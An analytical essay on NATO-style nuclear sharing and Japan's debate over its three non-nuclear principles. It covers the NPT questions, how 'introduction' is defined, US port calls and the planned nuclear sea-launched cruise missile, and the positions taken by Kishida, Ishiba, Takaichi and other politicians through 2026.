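In the strict sense, nuclear sharing means that a country without nuclear weapons keeps aircraft and crews ready to deliver another country's weapons in wartime. In a 2023 review of the practice, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues found that people often mistake it for giving an ally the bombs or the authority to launch them. NATO says in a February 2022 factsheet that its members share a mission and the political responsibility for it, and that this is "not the sharing of nuclear weapons".

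The weapon is the American B61, an unpowered bomb that an aircraft has to carry close to its target. *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States keeps 100 to 120 of them at six bases in five countries. Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany each have one base with 10 to 15 bombs. Italy has 10 to 15 at Ghedi and another 20 to 30 at Aviano, and Turkey has 20 to 30 at Incirlik.

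Britain may now be a sixth host of US nuclear bombs. The US Air Force has been rebuilding the nuclear facilities at its base at Lakenheath in eastern England, and may have flown bombs there in 2025. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) lists Britain only as a possible host in its figures for 2026, and ntv's *Rutte* (2026) still treated the question as open at the end of July. *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026) relayed a Financial Times story that talks on adding other hosts were under way, though an unnamed source said no agreement was imminent.

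Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian pilots would carry the bombs from four of the six established bases. The pilots and aircraft at Aviano are American. Turkey does not let the United States station fighter-bombers permanently at Incirlik, so American aircraft would have to fly in during a crisis to collect the bombs. Turkish and Greek F-16s have only a reserve role. A country can therefore host American nuclear weapons while playing little or no part in delivering them.

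Where allied pilots have the nuclear mission, a US Air Force unit on the base guards and maintains the bombs, and would hand them to the host's air force only on American orders. The bombs are kept in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters, usually one or two to a vault. Coded locks, introduced in the early 1960s, are meant to prevent unauthorized use. In 1960 a US congressional committee had found that some allies could in practice have launched the weapons on their own, and President John F. Kennedy halted deployments until security improved. In an account of its nuclear policy updated in May 2026, NATO says that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the bombs.

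### Who would authorise their use

All NATO members except France belong to the Nuclear Planning Group, founded in 1966, where they discuss nuclear policy, plans and exercises. According to NATO's factsheet, a nuclear mission needs the group's explicit political approval, followed by authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister.

Kristensen and colleagues doubt that a war would follow this procedure. NATO owns no nuclear weapons, so it has none to release, and they see no clear reason why a British prime minister would have to approve the use of an American bomb. They also find it hard to imagine all the allies agreeing on a strike unless one of them had already suffered a nuclear attack. Once a full nuclear exchange had begun, they find it hard to imagine there being time for high-level talks. The American commitment to consult has always allowed for a lack of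 time. Under the Athens Guidelines of 1962, the United States was to consult its allies before using nuclear weapons "if time permitted". Later procedures gave special weight to the views of the countries most directly affected, including those that supplied the aircraft or the territory.

A host country can also refuse to let its own pilots fly the mission. But the US president could still use an American submarine or bomber instead, and the host could not order a strike that he had refused.

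Some senior people in Tokyo seem to have misunderstood who controls the weapons under NATO's nuclear sharing. The Stimson Center cites an argument Takeo Akiba made years before he became head of Japan's National Security Secretariat. He thought that if Japan adopted the NATO model, Beijing and Pyongyang would conclude that Tokyo, not Washington, decided whether to use the bombs. NATO's own description of the arrangement does not support that conclusion.

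### The argument over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article I of the NPT forbids the nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and Article II forbids other parties to accept them. NATO (2024) argues that its sharing arrangement complies with both articles because the United States retains full custody and control of its bombs. It adds that American nuclear weapons had been in Europe since 1954, long before the treaty, and that every party accepted the practice, including Russia until 2015.

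The drafting history mostly supports NATO's position. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the two articles together. In 1966 the Soviet side made clear that it did not object to allies consulting and planning with the United States. It wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German control, and the Americans assured it that the United States would never give up its veto over launching its own weapons.

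Nuclear sharing is harder to reconcile with the treaty in wartime. As the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* explains, NATO policy allows military personnel from non-nuclear states to use the weapons in a conflict, and they train for this in peacetime. Once a Belgian pilot has taken off with a live American bomb, it is hard to maintain that Belgium has no control over a nuclear weapon. The United States told its allies in 1967, and the Senate in 1968, that no transfer would take place until there was a decision to go to war, and that the treaty would then no longer be controlling. The United States thereby protected the peacetime arrangement but conceded that the treaty might lapse just when a non-nuclear state was about to use a nuclear weapon.

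The Stimson Center says that a NATO-style nuclear sharing arrangement for Japan would inevitably violate Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is too strong, since the American interpretation of the treaty applied to allied territory in general and Japan could invoke it too. But Japan could not argue, as NATO does, that the other parties had accepted its sharing arrangement, because it had none when it joined the treaty in 1976.

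Pursuing nuclear sharing would also have weakened Japan's diplomacy. Russia was then preparing to place nuclear weapons in Belarus, on terms that resemble NATO's. On the day Kishida rejected sharing, his chief cabinet secretary, Hirokazu Matsuno, told reporters that a constitutional change in Belarus had made such a deployment possible and could lead to further instability. Japan could hardly have complained in those terms while considering American bombs for its own air bases. China responded to Abe by urging Japan to honour the NPT and the three principles.

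### Sharing and its neighbours

In much of the Japanese debate, "nuclear sharing" has referred to several different arrangements. The table shows who would hold and deliver the weapons in each.

| Arrangement | Where the weapons would be | Who would deliver them | Principles affected | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation without hosting | Outside Japan | American forces | None | Permitted |
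| Port call | On a visiting American ship | American forces | Non-introduction | Permitted, as the United States keeps control |
| Nuclear sharing | At air bases in Japan, in American custody | Japanese pilots, after an American release | Non-introduction, and arguably non-possession in wartime | Disputed |
| National arsenal | Under Japanese control | Japanese forces | Non-possession and non-production | Japan would have to withdraw |

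Even inside NATO, most countries consult on nuclear weapons without hosting them. Thirty-one of the 32 members sit in the Nuclear Planning Group, but only a handful have American bombs on their soil. Others send conventional aircraft to support the nuclear mission. In October 2025 NATO's annual nuclear exercise, Steadfast Noon, involved 71 aircraft from 14 countries and no live weapons. Japan already holds its own talks with Washington through the Extended Deterrence Dialogue. Under nuclear sharing, unlike the other American options, Japanese crews would drop the bomb.

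### From Abe's remarks to the LDP's silence

Abe called for a debate on nuclear sharing, but he did not ask the government to accept American bombs. He acknowledged that Japan belonged to the NPT and had the three non-nuclear principles, but said that discussing how countries keep the world secure should not be taboo. He cited the argument that Ukraine would have been safe inside NATO, and in the following days he repeated his call for a debate.

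Kishida rejected the idea on 28 February, when Maiko Tajima of the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party asked about Abe's remarks in the upper house budget committee. *Prime Minister Kishida rejects nuclear-sharing option* (Nakagawa and Higuchi, 2022) quotes him as calling sharing "unacceptable" for a country upholding the three principles. Kishida represented a Hiroshima constituency and had made a world without nuclear weapons his personal cause, so his answer probably surprised few people.

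His party was less united. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, reported that Takaichi, then the LDP's policy chief, and Tatsuo Fukuda, who chaired its General Council, wanted a debate. Fukuda's father, Yasuo, had caused the uproar of 2002 by saying that the principles could change. The leader of Komeito, then the LDP's coalition partner, rejected Abe's suggestion. So did the defence minister, Nobuo Kishi, Abe's younger brother, though the Lowy Institute suspected that he was following the prime minister more than expressing his own view.

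The Japan Innovation Party (JIP), then in opposition, went further than Abe in early March, backing a discussion of sharing and also calling for a reassessment of the three principles. After strong criticism, it dropped the call for reassessment a day later but still favoured a discussion of sharing. This position was odd, because Japan could not host American bombs without changing or breaking the third principle.

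On 10 March Rui Matsukawa, a member of Abe's faction, raised the subject with Kishida in the same upper house committee. Yamamoto (2022), in *In upper house budget committee, Prime Minister stresses adherence to three non-nuclear*, reported that Kishida now said political parties could discuss sharing and a national debate was conceivable, but the government would not take part because of the principles and the Atomic Energy Basic Act. This position let him refuse Abe's proposal without a fight with Abe's faction. When an opposition member, Shinkun Haku, told him that a prime minister from Hiroshima ought to rebuke his party's heavyweights, Kishida replied only that he had made the government's thinking clear.

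The LDP discussed nuclear sharing in mid-March, when a party panel on national security heard from outside experts. Hiroyuki Miyazawa, who directed the party's National Defense Division, said afterwards that almost everyone had agreed sharing was not appropriate for Japan. The proposals the party sent the government in April for the new National Security Strategy did not mention sharing. The subject had faded by the summer, and even China's missile launches around Taiwan that August did not revive it.

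The Stimson Center gives three reasons for the idea's quick end: Kishida dismissed it, the public had little interest in nuclear policy, and academics convinced LDP lawmakers that sharing would not work for Japan. Polls taken in March suggest the public was more interested than this implies. In a survey by the liberal Mainichi newspaper, 57 per cent of respondents said Japan should discuss sharing, as did more than 80 per cent in one by the conservative Sankei. But people could support a discussion without accepting the bombs, and the Stimson Center found that most Japanese people remained firmly opposed to them. The academics' effect on the LDP is more telling, since some of its members had initially wanted the debate.

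### The military case

The best argument for sharing is mainly about planning. Sugio Takahashi, of the defence ministry's National Institute for Defense Studies, argued that sharing would bring Japanese officers into operational planning for the shared weapons, on a need-to-know basis. He thought this would strengthen the alliance and reassure Japan better than anything else. The bombs would also be a visible sign of American commitment, which is much of their value in Europe.

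Other Japanese analysts point to a gap in firepower. China has many ballistic missiles that can destroy hardened targets, such as bunkers and reinforced aircraft shelters. The United States had no ground-launched ballistic missiles in the region when the analysts made their argument, and its cruise missiles do less damage to such targets. They reasoned that in a war over Taiwan, the allies could not rule out using nuclear weapons to close this gap, and that nuclear bombs on aircraft in Japan were one option. Albessard (2026), in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, reports that some advocates want storage sites in Japan and a nuclear role for its F-35A fighters. The Dutch air force has used the same type of aircraft for its nuclear mission since 2024, so the aircraft would not be an obstacle.

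Against this, the Stimson Center points out that NATO developed nuclear sharing for a land war. The bombs were meant for an enemy advancing across Europe, whereas the defence of Japan would take place mainly at sea and in the air. A pilot carrying a B61 towards a target in China would have to fly through or near some of the densest air defences in the world. But NATO's host countries have always known that they might use the bombs on or near their own territory, a worry that applies less to Japan because its likely targets lie across the sea.

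The bases are the greater problem. Albessard notes that Japan lacks strategic depth, meaning that it has little territory where forces would be beyond an enemy's easy reach. A typical European host base has 11 shelters with vaults, and secrecy would not protect such a base in Japan. Kristensen and colleagues have used satellite pictures to follow the rebuilding of the European bases, down to the new fences and loading areas, and the Chinese armed forces could do the same in Japan. They would not have to break open the vaults if they could wreck the runway or the aircraft.

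Keeping a few dozen nuclear bombs at known airfields, within range of hundreds of Chinese missiles, would make a crisis more dangerous by weakening what strategists call crisis stability, the condition in which neither side expects to gain by striking first. China would have a reason to destroy the bombs before the aircraft could disperse, and the United States and Japan would have a reason to use them before they lost them. The airfields would be targets in any case, as supporters can point out, because American and Japanese fighters already use them. But at present China could attack them without destroying American nuclear weapons, and so with less fear that Washington would take the attack as the start of a nuclear war.

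For these reasons, analysts who wanted more American nuclear options in Asia tended to prefer submarines. A submarine is much harder to find than an airfield, and a host country would only have to accept its visits. The Biden administration weakened this alternative in 2022 by declaring a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines unnecessary, but the United States now plans to deploy the missile by 2034. An American crew would fire it, so it could serve the military purpose without nuclear sharing.

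### Ishiba's version

Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister and LDP secretary-general, raised the idea again in the lower house budget committee on 15 February 2023. Higuchi (2023), in *Prime Minister Kishida reiterates that government will not discuss nuclear sharing*, reported Ishiba's claim that Japan could introduce nuclear sharing without breaking the three principles. Kishida answered that it would be unacceptable under the country's legal system, in which he included the principles and the Atomic Energy Basic Act. In the same exchange he called American extended deterrence indispensable.

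Whether Ishiba was right depends on what he meant by sharing. If Japan only joined in planning and consultation while the weapons stayed in Guam or at sea, his position was defensible, though most specialists would not call that sharing. If the weapons came to Japan, the third principle plainly ruled it out.

Kishida's reply was imprecise, because the principles are policy and only the Act is law. But the Act was relevant, because its peaceful-purposes rule more clearly bars Japanese pilots from carrying nuclear bombs than it bars an American ship from calling at a Japanese port. A cabinet that dropped the third principle would still have to deal with the Act before it could adopt the NATO model.

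Ishiba returned to the subject in an article for the Hudson Institute in Washington, published in September 2024 as he was winning the LDP leadership. He proposed an Asian version of NATO to deter China and wrote that it would have to consider sharing American nuclear weapons or bringing them into the region. His proposal made sharing depend on an alliance that did not exist and few Asian governments wanted.

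Ishiba became prime minister on 1 October 2024. In his first policy speech to the Diet three days later, he mentioned neither an Asian NATO nor nuclear sharing. His government instead pursued consultation with the United States and completed the extended deterrence guidelines that December. He also had little room to do more, because he governed with Komeito, which opposed sharing, and his coalition lost its lower house majority within a month of his taking office.

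### Takaichi's refusal

Takaichi faced fewer of these constraints. Komeito had left the coalition in October 2025, and the JIP, which still backed sharing, had replaced it. That December, after the unnamed official called for a Japanese bomb, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara also ruled out sharing. According to Jiji Press, he called it unacceptable under the principles and domestic law, which was essentially the answer Kishida gave in 2023.

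On 24 February 2026, soon after winning a general election by a wide margin, Takaichi told the lower house that she would not accept a framework in which Japan jointly managed American nuclear weapons, and that her government would adhere to the three principles (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Reiterates Eagerness to Enact Budget in Time*, 2026). A Mainichi report that Albessard cites described this as her personal view too.

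Members of the new lower house were more open to the idea than she was. In a Mainichi survey that month, 37 per cent of them thought Japan should explore sharing, 12 points more than in the previous poll. Every JIP member favoured opening the debate. Albessard interprets such figures as evidence that Japanese politicians can respectably discuss more than before, but not that a majority supports sharing itself. Some of the increase is probably due to the election, which changed who answered the survey as well as their opinions.

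### Why its supporters let it drop

Kishida's Hiroshima seat and Komeito's opposition are enough to explain why nuclear sharing was refused in 2022, but not why it was refused in 2026, when Takaichi was prime minister. She had once wanted the debate, and her coalition partner was urging her to hold it. She has also publicly doubted the third of the three non-nuclear principles, so the refusal was not simply a matter of her devotion to them. The better explanation is that politicians who looked closely at sharing found easier ways to get what they wanted from it.

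Those who wanted a say in American decisions could get most of what NATO's host countries have through consultation. The December 2024 guidelines reportedly provide for communication about nuclear use, and hosting bombs would have added little beyond the power to stop Japanese pilots from flying a nuclear mission. Those who wanted American weapons closer to China and North Korea could turn to submarines. This would mean changing one of the non-nuclear principles, but Japan would not have to deliver the weapons or build storage vaults, and there would be no dispute over Articles I and II. Those who wanted Japan itself to be able to order a nuclear strike would need a national arsenal.

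To adopt nuclear sharing, a cabinet would also have had to choose a base for the weapons. Okinawa has the largest concentration of American forces, but the Diet specifically resolved in 1971 that nuclear weapons must not enter it again. Anywhere else, the governor, the mayor and nearby residents would have learned that their area was to be a nuclear target. The United States would also have had to supply the bombs, which it has never publicly offered to do.

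The idea could return if the United States found new host countries in eastern Europe, or if Japanese leaders decided that the consultations lacked substance. So far even its most loyal supporters have asked for little. In its 2022 manifesto, the JIP conceded that NATO-style sharing would improve Japan's security only to a limited extent and was hard to reconcile with the three principles. It still wanted the discussion, to work out how Japan could take part in American nuclear planning.

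## What "introduction" means and the case for revising the third principle

Japanese politicians who lost interest in nuclear sharing could still ask for visits by American submarines. The third principle forbids the "introduction" of nuclear weapons, and whether it allows these visits depends on what that word covers. It translates *mochikomu*, a Japanese verb for bringing something in, which could mean storing warheads on Okinawa for years, a submarine's two-day stop in Yokosuka, or a bomber's flight across Japanese airspace without landing. Most people who want to revise the principle have submarines in mind, but the missile central to their argument is still almost six years from service.

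### What counts as bringing a weapon in

Japanese governments have held for more than half a century that "introduction" includes port calls by nuclear-armed ships and stopovers by nuclear-armed aircraft, according to a memo on Katsuya Okada's website by the working team 国家安全保障戦略WT.

They take a similar view of passage at sea. Foreign ships may normally cross a country's territorial waters if their passage is "innocent", meaning that it does not threaten the coastal state. Japan does not consider passage innocent if the ship is regularly equipped with nuclear weapons, and says it will in principle refuse permission. When a damaged Soviet nuclear submarine headed for Japanese waters in 1980, the government told it to keep out and then to leave. It accepted the passage as innocent only afterwards, on the assumption that the submarine had carried no nuclear weapons. The working team doubts that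 Japan can enforce this rule, and asks whether international law permits it.

Japan has avoided the problem in the places where it would come up most often. Its territorial waters extend 12 nautical miles from most of the coast but only 3 nautical miles in five straits, including the Tsugaru Strait between Honshu and Hokkaido, so ships of any country can sail down the middle without entering Japanese waters. The usual explanation is that the government wanted foreign ships with nuclear weapons to be able to pass without breaching the principles. Junichi Fukuda (2024), a researcher at the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo, gives this explanation in *「核共有及び核持ち込み」の議論で押さえておくべきポイント*, an essay on Ishiba's nuclear proposals.

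The American reading is narrower. In 1963, the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, defined "introduction" as the deployment or storage of nuclear weapons on Japanese soil, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Ohira approved entry of nuclear-armed vessels in 1963*. During the Cold War, confidential understandings based on this reading let American ships call at Japanese ports with nuclear weapons on board. An official inquiry disclosed this in 2010, after decades of government denials.

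A ship with its home port in Japan is harder to classify. In 1972 the US Navy wanted to base an aircraft carrier at Yokosuka. Wampler (2009), who edited the declassified papers for the National Security Archive, describes the argument that followed. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department warned that even Japanese people who supported the existing arrangements would distinguish between periodic visits and a home port. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird disagreed and rejected sending carriers without their nuclear weapons. Kuramitsu agrees with Johnson on the definition, since she treats the home-porting of nuclear-armed submarines as a visible form of introduction.

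| Act | Japanese government's reading | American reading |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent stationing on land | Introduction | Introduction |
| Temporary storage on land | Introduction | Introduction |
| Home port for a nuclear-armed ship | Introduction | Officials disagreed in 1972 |
| Port call or aircraft stopover | Introduction | Entry, which needs no consultation |
| Passage through territorial waters | Refused in principle | Entry, which needs no consultation |
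| Overflight | Usually treated as barred | Entry, which needs no consultation |

Atsuko Higashino, a professor at the University of Tsukuba, thinks the current debate ignores such distinctions. In Jiji Press' *Deterrence Can Be Enhanced without Nonnuclear Rule Change* (2026), an interview from August, she separated temporary port calls from full-scale introduction, and emergencies from peacetime. Advocates of revision want different things. Albessard cites a 2011 internal LDP report that recommended "2.5 non-nuclear principles", under which Japan would keep nuclear weapons off its land but accept port calls by American submarines carrying them. In June 2025 a group of former senior Self-Defense Forces officers went much further and wanted Japan to let nuclear-armed American aircraft fly over the country and be stationed there.

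### Neither confirming nor denying

The United States will neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship or aircraft has nuclear weapons on board. This policy keeps adversaries uncertain, but it also prevents Japan from checking whether its ally respects the third principle. Japanese governments have instead inferred that the United States has introduced no nuclear weapons, because it must consult Japan before introducing any and has never asked to do so. The inference is sound only if both governments mean the same thing by "introduction".

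In 1975 Kobe's city council voted unanimously to refuse ships carrying nuclear weapons, and the city began requiring every visiting foreign warship to certify that it carried none. American ships stayed away for 50 years, because a certificate would have broken Washington's policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship has nuclear weapons aboard. On 24 March 2025, the American minesweeper *Warrior* docked without a certificate. The foreign ministry had told the city that the government had "no doubt" the ship carried no nuclear weapons. In a letter of protest to the prime minister, the New Japan Women's Association (2025) objected that the ministry had no basis for this answer while the American policy remained in place.

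The ministry had better grounds for its confidence in the *Warrior* than the letter acknowledges, because the US Navy gave up nuclear weapons on its surface ships in the early 1990s. But Washington could reverse that decision, so the ministry's confidence shows little about how the principle would work if American ships began to carry nuclear weapons again.

Some supporters of revision find the official position dishonest. In Jiji Press' *Nuke-Armed Ship's Call on Japan to Help Deter China* (2026), Nobukatsu Kanehara, a former assistant chief cabinet secretary, said Tokyo's assertion that visiting American ships carry no nuclear weapons could be called a "lie" when Washington will not say so. The working team on Okada's side of politics also wanted to end the ambiguity, but did not propose dropping the principle. It pointed out that Washington could accept Japan's reading only by changing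 its policy of silence. Even then, the procedure would hardly be a consultation if Japan were certain to refuse every request.

### The argument for revision

The United States has pledged its strategic nuclear weapons to protect Japan, but Kanehara considers them too destructive for practical use. Tactical weapons are less powerful, so a threat to use them is easier to believe. If China keeps developing tactical weapons and threatens Japan with them, he wants the United States to be able to respond with the same kind of weapon. He asks how Japan can protect itself while telling its ally to keep nuclear weapons out. He thinks a port call by a nuclear-armed ship would help Japan tell China, "The United States will hit back if you fire at us."

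He would therefore abolish the third principle or rewrite it as a commitment not to let an adversary attack Japan with nuclear weapons. Kuramitsu reports that former officials in Japan and the United States have suggested the same change, which they call a "non-strike" principle. It would be an odd replacement for a principle that limits what Japan itself will allow, because it would state a hope about what China and North Korea will do.

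The argument for revision depends on four premises: American weapons deter better when they are near Japan or when an adversary can see them; the third principle is what keeps them away; adversaries would notice the change and take it seriously; and the United States would send the weapons once Japan gave permission.

### What American ships carry today

Most American ships, including the destroyers, carriers and attack submarines that use Japanese ports, currently have no nuclear weapons to bring into Japan. Kanehara accepts this, and said that Japan need not consider the possibility at present. In the mid-1980s the US Navy put nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles, with a range of 2,500 kilometres, on surface ships and attack submarines. President George H. W. Bush announced their withdrawal in 1991, and the Navy had removed them by mid-1992. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed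 Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)* (2025) explains that the Navy kept the option of returning them to attack submarines, which some observers saw as a reassurance to allies in Asia. The Navy finished retiring the missiles in 2013.

The exception is the Navy's 14 Ohio-class submarines, which carry long-range ballistic missiles. Wolfe (2026) told Congress in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* that they hold about 70 per cent of America's deployed nuclear warheads. Since 2020 some of their missiles have carried a low-yield warhead, the W76-2, which weakens Kanehara's claim that the United States can offer only very destructive weapons. One of these submarines, the *Kentucky*, visited Busan in South Korea in July 2023, and some Japanese lawmakers have cited the visit as a model.

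Fukuda accepts that Japan could copy it immediately but thinks such a visit would have political value and make little military sense. These submarines survive by hiding, and a publicised port call reveals where they are. Their missiles are designed to fly great distances, so bringing them closer to the target gains nothing and may force the crew to use an awkward trajectory. China might also mistake the launch of even one low-yield warhead for the start of a full strategic attack.

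Aircraft are easier to see. A bomber can fly to Japan in a crisis and turn back at any time before it fires. But Fukuda notes that Chinese missiles could hit the airfields it would use, and that the United States can fly bombers from Guam, Alaska or the American mainland instead. Land-based missiles would be mobile and quick to fire, but the United States has no plans for a nuclear version of the ones it is now sending to Asia.

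### A missile for the 2030s

The nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile (SLCM-N), a successor to the nuclear Tomahawk, is the weapon that best fits the revisionists' argument. Donald Trump's first administration proposed it in 2018. Joe Biden's administration tried to cancel it, but Congress kept funding it and in 2023 passed a law requiring the Navy to have it in service by 30 September 2034. A later law requires a limited capability two years earlier. Wolfe, the admiral in charge of the programme, said in April 2026 that the Navy was on track to meet both deadlines, though only a small number of missiles would be ready by the earlier one.

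*U.S. Navy Contracts Raytheon to Advance Development of Submarine-Launched Nuclear Cruise Missile* (Satam, 2026) reports that Raytheon's parent company announced an agreement on 24 November to take the missile from early concepts into focused development. The Navy plans to put it on Virginia-class attack submarines and a proposed new battleship.

Funding for the missile is less certain. The administration requested none for fiscal 2027 because the Navy was still spending a large sum Congress provided in 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*, the Navy expects to ask for another $6.1 billion through fiscal 2031. Senator Deb Fischer, a Republican who supports the missile, warned in May that the gap could put the 2032 deadline at risk, as reported in ExchangeMonitor's *Fischer criticizes lack of SLCM-N funding, discourages reconciliation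 process* (2026). The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, and Mauroni (2026), in *A Fairwell to the Nuclear Sea-Launched Cruise Missile*, expects them to cancel the missile. He is a long-standing critic of the programme, and Congress has rescued it before. Still, a Japanese cabinet that revised the third principle in 2026 for this missile would depend on American budgets for most of a decade.

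If the missile enters service, the third principle will become much harder to apply. Virginia-class submarines are general-purpose vessels, and only some would carry nuclear missiles. The United States would refuse to say which, so the Japanese government could no longer infer from general American policy, as it can now, that a visiting attack submarine has no nuclear weapons aboard. Kanehara, who expects the missile somewhat later than the Navy does, says Tokyo would then have to admit that it accepts American ships without knowing what they carry.

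New Zealand faced the same choice in the 1980s. In 1985 its government turned away an American destroyer because Washington would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons, and the following year the United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand. Washington would have more reason to compromise with Japan, which is far more important to American strategy, but Japan also has far more to lose.

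### Whether nearness deters

Even a working SLCM-N would not establish the first premise. American submarines can operate freely in the sea around Japan, and a missile with the range of the old Tomahawk could reach Beijing from international waters south of Kyushu. Wolfe told Congress that the new missile would provide a nuclear presence in a region "without dependence on allied host nations". The Navy is promoting it partly because it would not need the permission that Japanese revisionists want to give.

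A submarine on patrol can be close to China without being detected, which protects it. A submarine in Yokosuka is visible, but an observer on the quay could not tell whether it carried nuclear missiles unless Washington broke its rule against disclosing this. Fukuda sees some advantage in the uncertainty, since an enemy might hesitate to attack any submarine that could be carrying nuclear weapons. But the enemy would have the same doubt about a submarine in the open Pacific.

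Fukuda concludes that bringing nuclear weapons into Japan would add only slightly to military deterrence and would mainly reassure the Japanese. He cites Denis Healey, a British defence secretary in the 1960s, who said that American retaliation needed to be only 5 per cent credible to deter the Soviet Union but 95 per cent credible to reassure the Europeans. Reassurance is a different benefit from the one Kanehara describes, and Japan might get it through consultation.

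The second premise is more plausible for port calls than for deterrence as a whole. American submarines could still operate near Japan under the principle, but it could disrupt their routine. The Navy plans to store and load the new missiles at its bases in Georgia and Washington state, so a submarine patrolling the western Pacific could not unload them nearby before stopping at Yokosuka for supplies or repairs. If Japan enforced the principle, the Navy would have to keep its nuclear-armed submarines out of Japanese ports or send submarines to the region without the missiles. Some researchers cited by Albessard favour revision for this reason. Their argument is narrower than Kanehara's, and better, because it depends on where crews can rest and refit and not on how Beijing would react to a visit.

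Adversaries would notice a visit if the allies publicised it. North Korea fired two ballistic missiles within a day of the *Kentucky*'s arrival in Busan, and its defence minister then warned that such deployments might meet the conditions for nuclear use in the country's 2022 law. This reaction suggests that port calls carry some danger, and it does not prove that the visit made an attack less likely.

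### Higashino's reply and the revisionists' answers

Higashino concentrates on the last premise. She argues that permission from Tokyo would not necessarily bring American nuclear weapons to Japan, so it might add nothing to deterrence. Japan would first need to examine American policy and naval practice in detail. She thinks Japan can strengthen deterrence through conventional forces without changing the principle. She considers crises involving cyberattacks and attempts to manipulate opinion more likely than the Chinese nuclear attack that supporters of revision emphasise. She advises making military facilities, roads and ports quicker to repair, to persuade an adversary that attacking Japan would achieve little.

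Kanehara can answer that Japan would need some nuclear response from its ally if China threatened to use a tactical nuclear weapon. This is a fair objection to Higashino's remedy, but it doesn't refute her main point, because the response could come from a submarine or bomber outside Japan.

Additional conventional forces might even compete for space with the missile Kanehara wants. The Biden administration argued in 2023 that putting nuclear cruise missiles on attack submarines would leave less room for conventional ones. In a war over Taiwan, Japan would probably have more use for the conventional missiles, at least until someone threatened to use nuclear weapons.

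Fukuda suggests a better answer to the charge that permission alone would change nothing. If a Japanese government accepted American nuclear weapons despite strong opposition at home, China might see this as evidence of Japan's resolve and its unity with the United States. The military effect would be small, but the political signal could deter China. But a government can send this signal only if it wins the argument at home. A cabinet that tried to revise the principle and then retreated would show how limited Japanese support for nuclear deterrence is. Kanehara recognises this risk, calling the issue one that "divides the nation" and saying Takaichi will fail if she appears to force the change through. He wants an expert panel to debate it openly, and the government to revise the principle only if a majority supports doing so.

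Higashino also wants a panel if the government decides to act, but she would leave the principle out of the revision of the security documents. She expects that changing the principle would damage Japan's standing as an opponent of nuclear weapons and let China claim that Japan was becoming a nuclear power. China's defence ministry was already making such a claim in June, and Beijing would probably repeat it whatever Japan did. The prospect of that accusation is therefore only a limited argument against revising the principle, though a formal change would make the accusation more persuasive in other countries.

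Others fear that American nuclear weapons in Japanese ports would draw Japan into American wars, and Higashino expects many Japanese people to share this fear. But American bases already expose Japan to that danger, and a submarine that stays for a few days is less of a fixed target than bombs stored permanently at an air base.

On the evidence available, the military case for revising the principle now is weak. Supporters of revision want Japan to admit a weapon that does not exist, on submarines that would not need to enter port to use it. They have a stronger case for deciding before the early 2030s how Japan would treat a visit by a submarine that might be armed. The options Kuramitsu lists include abandoning the principle, adopting the American definition, keeping the present reading but allowing an exception in an emergency, and refusing the submarines entry. Adopting the American definition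 would solve the navy's problem without allowing weapons on land. It would also confirm critics' decades-old suspicion that the principle never meant what Japanese governments told voters.

### From Takaichi's book to Koizumi's "taboos"

Takaichi has doubted the third principle for years. In March 2022 she asked on television whether Japan could be safe if, in a crisis, it refused to let American ships carrying nuclear weapons dock, refuel or even enter its waters. Takenaka (2026), in *Takaichi’s Security Agenda After the Landslide Election*, connects these remarks to her 2024 book. She wrote there that Japan could keep promising not to possess or produce nuclear weapons, but that the ban on introduction was "not realistic" if Japan expected American extended deterrence. Kuramitsu quotes another passage, in which Takaichi worried that in an "ultimate crisis" the promise to adhere to the three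 principles "would become an obstacle".

As prime minister, Takaichi has been more guarded. On 11 November 2025 an opposition member asked in the Diet whether the new security documents would retain the principles. "I cannot make a definitive statement," she answered, according to a Reuters report carried by Arab News, *Japan PM wavers on nuclear arms question in sign of possible shift* (2025). Three days later, Japanese newspapers reported that the LDP had begun to discuss a review. Takayuki Kobayashi, the party's policy chief, said on 20 November that it had a responsibility to hold talks "without any sacred cows". On 26 November Takaichi told the Diet that she had not explicitly ordered a re-evaluation. The party was split, with Gen Nakatani in favour of a review and Fumio Kishida against it.

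The February 2026 general election gave her more room to act. Takenaka calculates that parties reluctant to change Japan's security posture fell from 202 lower house seats to 59. He notes that revising the third principle might not require new legislation, so the coalition's lack of an upper house majority need not stop her. During the campaign she declined to say whether she would revise the principles, because work on the documents was under way.

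Her coalition partner, the JIP, was bolder and made its own proposal in June 2026, while the LDP's proposal did not mention revising the third principle. *Japan's security policy under Prime Minister Takaichi* (Gaens, 2026) reports that the JIP has pushed for Japan to introduce nuclear-powered submarines with vertical missile launchers early, arguing that they are the only way to counter China's growing naval reach. Gaens describes the LDP, including Takaichi, as more cautious. The submarines would be Japanese vessels carrying conventional missiles, so they would not breach the three principles. They would, however, raise the question of whether the Atomic Energy Basic Act, which limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, allows a warship to run on a reactor.

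Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi reopened the wider debate on 22 July by calling for a discussion of nuclear deterrence "without setting any taboos". He did not say which policy, if any, he wanted to change. The next day Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said the government firmly adhered to the three principles as its policy, but would not say whether it planned to review them, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Says It Remains Committed to Nonnuclear Principles* (2026).

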